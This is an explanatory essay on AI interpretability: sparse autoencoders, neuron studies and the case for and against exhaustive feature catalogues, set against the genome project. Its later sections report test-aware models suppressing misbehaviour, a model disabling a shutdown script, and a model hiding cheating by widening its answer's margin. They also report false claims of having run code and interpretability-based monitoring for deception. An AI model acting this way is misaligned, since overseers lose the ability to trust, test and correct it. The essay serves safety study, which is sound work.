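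The short list of components accounted for only 55 percent of the variation in the feature patterns, and some of what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists may lie in the rest. Leask and colleagues also note that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. They argue that making SAEs larger is unlikely to reveal canonical units, but they don't rule out that such units exist. They advise researchers to choose the SAE size that suits the task.

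In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026), a group that includes Nikhil Garg and Jon Kleinberg disagreed, proposing that atomic features do exist and that an SAE finds the most common ones first. If so, a longer list should keep the earlier entries and add rarer ones. It should also contain a broad feature alongside its narrower versions, instead of replacing one with the others. They report that these predictions held for SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features.

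This fits Anthropic's result on rare concepts and is some evidence that the entries are less arbitrary than Leask and colleagues feared. The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, since 879 of the 1,536 features in the GPT-2 comparison had a close match in the shorter list. Garg's group also used a different kind of network, embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers for uses such as search. Even if the theory is right, it only explains the order of the list of features, which has no known end because there are always rarer concepts to find.

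### Features in a network that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues asked whether good labels show that an SAE has found something the model learned. They took open language models from the Pythia series, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and spread, which destroyed everything the models had learned. They trained SAEs on both the scrambled and original models, had a language model label 100 features from each SAE, and tested the labels on marked passages.

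In many settings, the scrambled models' features scored about as well as the trained models' features. The gap was wider in the smallest models. In a control, a trained model received fresh random numbers in place of each token, so a repeated word was represented by different numbers each time. Labels for the control did little better than chance.

A likely reason is that the text itself is orderly. Even a random network turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so an SAE can find an easily labelled feature that is active on that word. Heap and colleagues found that features in every layer of the scrambled models tended to be active on one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts.

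The result shows that a high average labeling score is weak evidence for a catalogue. Heap and colleagues recommend running the same tests on randomized networks as a routine check, along with measures of how abstract the features are. Gene finders had a similar problem with stretches of DNA that looked like genes by chance, until comparisons between species helped them discard many. The result doesn't show that SAE features are illusions, however. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, passed a different test when it changed the model's replies.

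### The case for listing neurons after all

In the fall of 2026 several researchers returned to studying neurons, which have a definite number. Cammarata, who helped discover the cat-and-car neuron and now works at Goodfire, argued in his October essay that he and others had misread it. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape that cat faces and cars share. In preliminary checks of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata looked separately at each neuron's positive and negative activations. He estimated that about 90 percent of these halves have one main function and another 7 percent have two related ones.

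In November, his colleagues gave more detail in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of another Qwen model. They could switch off the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations they tested while increasing the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons by experimenting on them. Given a description, a language model could predict with 95 percent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. This test was fairly easy because it used random text for comparison, and EleutherAI had already warned that random passages are poor at exposing descriptions that are too broad.

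*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written as part of a fellowship program at Anthropic, examines what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for seemingly unrelated questions about a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel. It makes the word "John" more likely in both cases, because the program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is the Gospel of John. An earlier automated label, based on when the neuron is active, did not mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

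Other researchers are less convinced. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated Goodfire's switching-off test on 23 open models with the same 2.9 percent limit. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons at each token, and in the Gemma 3 series this share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the number of neurons needed rose with model size, and the largest Gemma 3 model used about 20 times as many as the smallest.

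Both sides may be partly right about superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models pack overlapping patterns into the residual stream, where space is limited, but not into the neurons, where the interference would cause too many errors. If so, neurons could be reasonable units for one part of a model, but researchers would need other units for the rest.

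Counting neurons doesn't show how many things they do, either. Cammarata acknowledges that his 90 percent depends on how weak an activation he counts and on what he considers one job. The *Neuron Persona Library* avoids this difficulty by asking one narrow question about every neuron. It pushed each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons up and then down and asked the model, "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus. The survey is complete in a way that no list of features has been, but it covers only one prompt, and no human has checked the labels.

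Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in free text and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. Because the descriptions are free text, the method doesn't need a fixed list of features. Anthropic used it to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested, though its output didn't mention this.

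### One model's catalogue and another's

One human reference genome can serve every laboratory because people's genomes are so alike, but separately trained networks are not alike in this way. Neuron 271 in layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, the one behind the smallpox reply, corresponds to no particular neuron in Gemma 3. SAEs do not carry over between networks either. Bloom told a forum reader who wanted to study Pythia that they would need SAEs made for Pythia, and Google DeepMind had to train new SAEs when it moved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3.

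Ho is more hopeful that findings will carry over, because researchers have seen similar features and circuits develop in different networks. The clearest case of reuse so far is between versions of one model. Google made the chat versions of Gemma 3 by training the original models further. For these versions, McDougall and colleagues adjusted the SAEs they had trained on the originals instead of starting again, because earlier work had shown that most of the features would still apply.

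## The case for and against characterizing neural networks exhaustively

No one knows where a list of a model's features would end, and a new model usually needs a new list. Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to attempt a complete account of a network anyway. "Ambitious" researchers want to understand everything inside it, including how the parts work together. "Pragmatic" researchers start with a particular problem, such as a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test, and study as much of the network as the problem requires.

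Unlike the biologists of 1986, interpretability researchers already have their raw data, so they are arguing about how much of a network to explain. Their leading critics pursued the ambitious goal themselves before giving it up.

### One search instead of many

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), then at OpenAI, proposed studying neural networks as objects of natural science, much as biologists study organisms. They worked mainly on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and asked what researchers would see if they spent thousands of hours tracing every neuron and its connections. They expected to find features, which connect to form circuits. They also suspected that similar features and circuits form in different networks, an idea they called universality.

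If universality holds, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" once and use it for every image network. If it mostly fails, Olah and colleagues wrote, the field would have to study a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was that a couple of simple kinds of feature had appeared in several image networks.

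Even a catalogue of one model could save work. If it costs $1 million to make and saves researchers $1,000 per question about the model, it pays for itself after 1,000 questions. The National Research Council committee made the same argument for its ordered collection of DNA fragments. But biologists have had decades to use the human sequence, while a model's catalogue has to pay for itself before researchers lose interest in the model, unless some of the entries also apply to the next one.

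### What nobody thought to look for

Olah and colleagues found many neurons that respond to curves, as one might expect. They also found neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of a small patch of an image and a smooth pattern on the other. Nobody had predicted these, but they make sense because an object in focus against a blurred background produces this contrast at its edge.

The survey only gave the researchers a hypothesis about what the neurons do, which they then tested. For the curve neurons, they generated images that activate each neuron as strongly as possible, rotated real images to see when the neuron stopped responding, and read the curve-detecting procedure from the weights. They also set the weights by hand to carry out that procedure, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

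Language models have produced similar surprises. Two researchers using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to study why models make things up came across features that seemed to track whether the model knows anything about a person or thing. When they strengthened some of these features, the model invented answers instead of admitting ignorance, and when they strengthened others, it said "I don't know" to easy questions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind in December 2025, gives this example. It is also the fullest statement of the case against complete reverse-engineering, so both sides accept that unselective surveys lead to discoveries.

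They don't have to agree that a survey should be complete. People can find surprises in a list of 16,000 features as well as in a list of a million, and finding the rarest features takes much more work.

### Whether uses will follow

Christopher Potts of Stanford University, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, lists findings that later improved AI systems. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to examine what an image network responds to and used it to build a better network. The discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that help it continue a repeated pattern, led to better designs for another kind of language model. These cases show that studying a network's insides can be useful. But Potts chose them because they succeeded, as Goodman chose her examples in 1999, and none of his cases required a complete catalogue.

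Leo Gao of OpenAI's interpretability team wants safety research to explain why its methods work, because such knowledge is more likely to remain useful if future AI systems differ greatly from current ones. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he published in December 2025 as his personal view, he compares many safety methods to fixing a program by changing settings until it works again. Someone who doesn't know why the fix worked can't tell when it will stop working.

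A reader commenting on the Google DeepMind essay argued more broadly that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had the theories. If researchers must state the expected benefit of every project, the reader argued, their field may lose its most important discoveries. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps. The DeepMind team accepts that basic science may produce rare results of enormous value and wants some researchers to pursue it. The team thinks too many already do, because they enjoy it, but admits it finds this hard to measure.

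### Knowing that nothing was missed

A partial list can show that something is present but not that it is absent. Biologists, for example, needed the whole yeast sequence to check whether yeast lacked a gene. Safety researchers would like to rule things out in a model too, such as anything that would lead it to deceive its users deliberately.

In a 2022 paper on superposition in toy models, researchers at Anthropic wrote that being able to list every feature would be a significant step toward such a guarantee. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023), also at Anthropic, treated superposition as the problem to solve first because the field's larger goals depended on solving it.

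This is the best argument for completeness, since a partial survey cannot serve the same purpose. However, a list of features would not be enough. A model might deceive people through a combination of features that are harmless separately, so researchers would also have to know how the features interact.

In a July 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Robert Wiblin suggested that even if researchers understood 90 percent of a model, deception could be in the other 10 percent, or in the last 1 percent. Nanda doesn't expect interpretability, or any other single method, to rule out deception. He wants developers to use several imperfect safeguards together.

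If three safeguards each miss 10 percent of dangerous models and their failures are independent, only 0.1 percent will get past all three. But the failures may not be independent, because a model that recognizes when people are testing it could get past several safeguards for the same reason. Someone who expects such shared failures has more reason to want a complete account of the model, if one is possible.

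### Google DeepMind changes course

In his introduction to the interview, Wiblin said Nanda thought the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead". Nanda did not think researchers could overcome the technical and practical barriers before competition pushed companies to deploy AI systems as capable as people. He still expected interpretability to be useful.

The Google DeepMind team gave its technical reasons that December. An SAE's copy of a model's activity contains errors, and the team saw no sign that these would go away. Larger SAEs kept finding concepts that smaller ones had missed. Networks also show "self-repair": when researchers disable one part, other parts compensate, so the experiment may understate what the disabled part was doing. Newer models also write long chains of reasoning and use software tools, so explaining one action requires explaining a long series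 of steps, some of them partly random.

The team thinks a network has some clear structure, which explains the main features of its behavior, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect its performance. In the team's view, researchers have succeeded by studying the clear structure and have made little progress on the rest, though it can't rule out that more time and money would change this.

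Its other complaint is about measurement. The team spent much of 2024 improving SAEs and judged them by how accurately they copied a model's activity with a given number of features. Afterward it could not say how small the error had to be, or what a smaller error would let anyone do. It now prefers tasks with a clear result. In one, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and ask colleagues who don't know the goal to find it.

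The team's main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic. The model's rate of misaligned behavior on the company's existing tests had dropped to zero, apparently because it had become much better at recognizing tests. Jack Lindsey's group found a pattern of activity associated with being tested, and when they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The group had derived its best pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Patterns from SAEs did no better, despite years of work on SAEs.

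This is one case, and the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to suppress. Another possible explanation for the 8 percent is that the pattern included something related to misbehavior itself, so removing it changed the model's conduct directly. The Google DeepMind team doubts this but calls it an important possibility to check.

The team could sometimes explain a model's behavior without examining its internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that it would be shut down before it finished a set of math problems, it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Researchers read its written reasoning and found confusion about which instruction took priority. When they made clear that the shutdown did, the model always complied.

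The team asks in its essay whether it is "just giving up", and answers that, strictly speaking, it is giving up on complete reverse-engineering. It doesn't want everyone else to stop pursuing that ambitious approach, which it considers one bet among several.

### The ambitious reply

Gao says the pragmatic approach is like looking for a bug in a program with print statements, which show a few values at a time and may give a misleading overall picture. A debugger, which lets the programmer stop the program and inspect everything, often exposes several wrong assumptions at once. He thinks researchers will need something like a debugger when they can't tell from a model's behavior whether it is scheming.

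Gao also disputes the idea that ambitious research lacks clear measures of success. To test a feature's explanation, researchers can replace its real activity with the activity that the explanation predicts, and see whether the model still performs as well. To test a circuit, they can disable everything outside it. In the strictest versions of such tests, every existing method scores zero. He takes this to mean that the field has plenty of room to measure progress. The scores also show that researchers are far from fully explaining a network.

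Work on weaker tests has progressed. In 2022 researchers explained a simple behavior in GPT-2, choosing the right name to complete a sentence, with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that bring in information from earlier tokens. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit included more than 1,500. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

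The comparison makes the newer work look stronger than it is, because Gao's group trained models that are easier to interpret instead of explaining an existing one. Gao guesses that researchers could extend the method to existing models. He proposes building an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and using the lessons from it to make an interpretable GPT-2. He concedes that fully understanding neural networks might not be possible.

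### Can anyone hold all the detail?

A commenter on Gao's essay doubted that full understanding was a sensible goal. If full understanding means that a person can answer any question about an AI system, that person would have to know everything in it, and the system has absorbed far more detail about the world than anyone can remember.

The person might instead look up only what a particular question requires, but they would still have to consider all the detail to show that nothing elsewhere in the system invalidates the answer. They could settle for a good approximation, but the commenter saw little reason to call that work ambitious. The commenter still liked most of the ambitious research projects and wanted them to continue.

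A catalogue is useful partly because nobody has to remember it, even though the objection is convincing about what one person can know. No geneticist has memorized the 3 billion letters of the human genome, but a computer can search all of them for places where a gene editor might cut by mistake. That search works because the biologist can tell the computer exactly what to look for and it can check each site separately. Nobody can yet describe deception as precisely, and its parts may be spread across a network. A complete catalogue would therefore support a claim that a model contains no deception only if researchers also learned how to search it for deception.

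Another commenter defended the ambitious approach on different grounds, arguing that a model trained to stop showing an internal sign of bad behavior may learn to hide the sign and keep the behavior. Researchers who understood what produced the behavior could correct the cause instead. They might also be able to hand much of the work to AI systems, but the objection about detail would still apply in another form, because they would have to decide whether to trust those systems' answers.

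### Catalogues against simple probes

A probe is a simple classifier that detects one concept from a model's activations. To make one, researchers collect examples with and without the concept, record the model's activations on each, and find a weighted sum of those activations that separates the two groups. They have to choose the concept in advance, as a geneticist chooses a gene in a candidate-gene study. Researchers can also build a probe from SAE features.

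*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with simpler methods. SAE features did better on some datasets, but adding them to combinations of simpler methods did not consistently improve results. SAEs also looked promising for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but the researchers then got similar results without them. Nanda was a co-author, so the paper is not independent support for his team's view.

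Probes built from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features mostly did not perform better on unfamiliar data, contrary to the Google DeepMind team's expectations. The team mentions one study in which SAEs were better at detecting personal information, except in English text, where they were worse.

The probe results show that people don't need a catalogue to find something they can already identify. Someone who builds a probe for a known concept already has examples of it and only needs to detect more. This doesn't contradict the finding in genetics that scans of the whole genome beat tests of chosen genes, because choosing genes is a different problem. Psychiatrists had to guess which genes affect depression, and they guessed badly.

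*Position* (2025), subtitled "Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns", makes this distinction in defense of SAEs. It argues that the negative results come from tasks in which researchers supply the concept, and that SAEs are most useful for finding unknown concepts. For example, they might reveal an unsuspected factor that predicts patients' health, or one that biases a model.

The distinction is sound, but it doesn't account for all the negative evidence. Finding a misleading correlation in data is a kind of discovery, and Kantamneni and colleagues could do that with simple methods too. Researchers have made real discoveries with SAEs, such as the features for known and unknown names, but there is no count of how many discoveries SAEs yield for a given amount of work, compared with other ways of exploring a model.

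### Feature catalogues in the 2026 system cards

AI companies publish system cards, which are reports on how they tested a model before release. In February 2026, Anthropic described trying SAE features and other interpretability methods as practical tools when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6. It went much further in April with Claude Mythos Preview.

For that model, Anthropic trained an SAE on one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. It found the features that matched a list of concepts chosen in advance, including deception, unsafe behavior and distress, and added some that had stood out in individual investigations. During the later stages of training, it sampled records of the model's work and flagged any in which one of these features was active above the 99th percentile of a comparison set. Another Claude model sorted the flagged records, and people reviewed the most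 worrying groups. The company had never done this on such a scale before.

One of these alerts exposed a faulty training task. The task required Claude to delete some files, but because of a bug Claude had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active as Claude planned this. The solution worked, but rewarding it might have taught the model to ignore restrictions.

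SAE features also helped Anthropic distinguish an accident from a cover-up in a case of cheating. An early version of the model had instructions not to read certain database records, but an overly broad search returned the answer to its task. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Once the answer appeared, features related to cheating became active, and the model submitted the answer with a wider margin of error to avoid suspicion. Much of this was also clear from the model's reasoning alone, since it had written that the margin should be "tight but not implausibly tight".

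In the monitoring work, Anthropic used the catalogue mostly as an index to look up concepts it already had in mind. Probes can often detect such concepts too, but these examples don't show whether probes would have flagged the same records.

The features' effects on behavior were also hard to interpret. When the researchers strongly amplified a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model became more likely to refuse a risky action, apparently because the feature also represents the action as bad. A feature's effects often changed as training continued, so researchers could not explain a change in behavior just by measuring how active the feature was. In some cases Anthropic learned more by searching the training data for key phrases.

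Besides SAE features, Anthropic used "emotion vectors", patterns of activity that it derived from stories about characters feeling particular emotions. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026), a cosmologist at Cambridge, criticized Anthropic's system card for not reporting both kinds of evidence together for the episodes that matter most for safety. This makes it harder to choose between two explanations that both fit the published results.

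By September Anthropic was using a different tool for this kind of analysis. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an AI investigator equipped with a natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's activity in free text. The card's section on model internals does not mention SAE features. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, the newer method is attractive because its text descriptions are readable immediately, whereas someone still has to interpret an SAE's list of features.

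The investigator looked for cases where the model's internal activity differed from what it wrote. In one case, an early version of the model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it had no way to run the code. The text descriptions indicated that it was making up the experiment. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* also credits the method with helping to find the training data that had made an early Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answer English questions in other languages. The descriptions can be wrong, however. Anthropic had warned in April that they may include invented details, and that a concept is more credible if it recurs.

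One company's change of method shows that researchers can search a model for surprises without a fixed list of its parts, though it doesn't show that feature catalogues have failed. Such a search could satisfy both the critics of catalogues and the supporters of unselective surveys.

### The conditions compared

In the table, "for" marks conditions that make it more worthwhile to characterize neural networks exhaustively, and "against" marks conditions that make it less worthwhile.

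| Condition | Human genome | Neural networks | Which way it cuts | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed end point | About 3 billion letters | A fixed number of weights and neurons, but no agreed list of features | Against | Fairly strong |
| Stable object | Many laboratories still use a reference from 2013 | Companies replace their leading models within months | Against | Strong for leading models, weak for open ones |
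| Object shared across individuals | One reference serves nearly everyone | Separately trained networks need separate catalogues, but some features recur | Against | Moderate |
| Falling unit cost | From about $9 million per genome in 2007 to $10,000 in 2011 | From about $200,000 to $1,300 for labeling 1.5 million features | For | Strong for labels, weak for the whole job |
| Test organisms | Yeast, worm and fly | Small models | Slightly for | Weak |
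| Ease of experiment | Impossible or slow in people | Fast and repeatable | Both ways | Strong |

A catalogue of one model may have little time to be useful before a newer model replaces it. Anthropic (2026) introduced Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, followed on September 1. In between, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, presented that model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. Anyone who has downloaded an open model's weights can keep them unchanged, and researchers still study GPT-2, which dates from 2019. However, the models that researchers can preserve this way are usually not the ones whose safety matters most.

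Labeling costs have fallen impressively. At the lower price, labeling the billion active features that Anthropic's researchers expected to need for very rare concepts would cost about $870,000. But that excludes training the SAE, which would probably cost far more, and covers only one layer. Many of the cheap labels are also flawed. With DNA, biologists could at least calculate the remaining cost by multiplying the number of letters left by the price per letter.

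Small models take fewer resources to study, and Gao hopes that the same patterns will recur in larger ones. The Google DeepMind team is wary of models as small as GPT-2 Small because researchers may end up studying quirks that don't carry over. Small models also lack some of the behavior that most worries safety researchers. The team says that before 2025, apart from minor cases, nobody had observed models acting differently because they recognized a test. Yeast was also an imperfect guide to humans, but biologists could check what carried over by putting human genes into yeast cells. Interpretability researchers have no equally direct test for most features.

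Neural networks have their clearest advantage in experiments. In one that Nanda described to Wiblin, researchers ask a model which sport Michael Jordan plays and then which sport Babe Ruth plays. They copy the activity of one part of the network from the first run into the second. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that part was carrying the relevant information. Researchers can repeat this as often as they like with everything else unchanged, which is impossible with a human brain.

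Experiments on neural networks are fast, which helps both sides. Researchers can test the entries in a catalogue much faster than biologists can find out what a gene does. But someone with a specific question can also test it without waiting for a catalogue. In the genome debate, the slowness of targeted work was one of the main arguments for sequencing the whole genome.

Experiments that are easy to run can still be hard to interpret. Nanda's example was a well-known attempt to edit a model's knowledge so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit seemed to work, since the model gave train directions to Rome. But when later researchers mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered "Rome". The edit had apparently made "Rome" so strong a response that it overrode other facts, and the model may still have stored the fact that the tower is in Paris.
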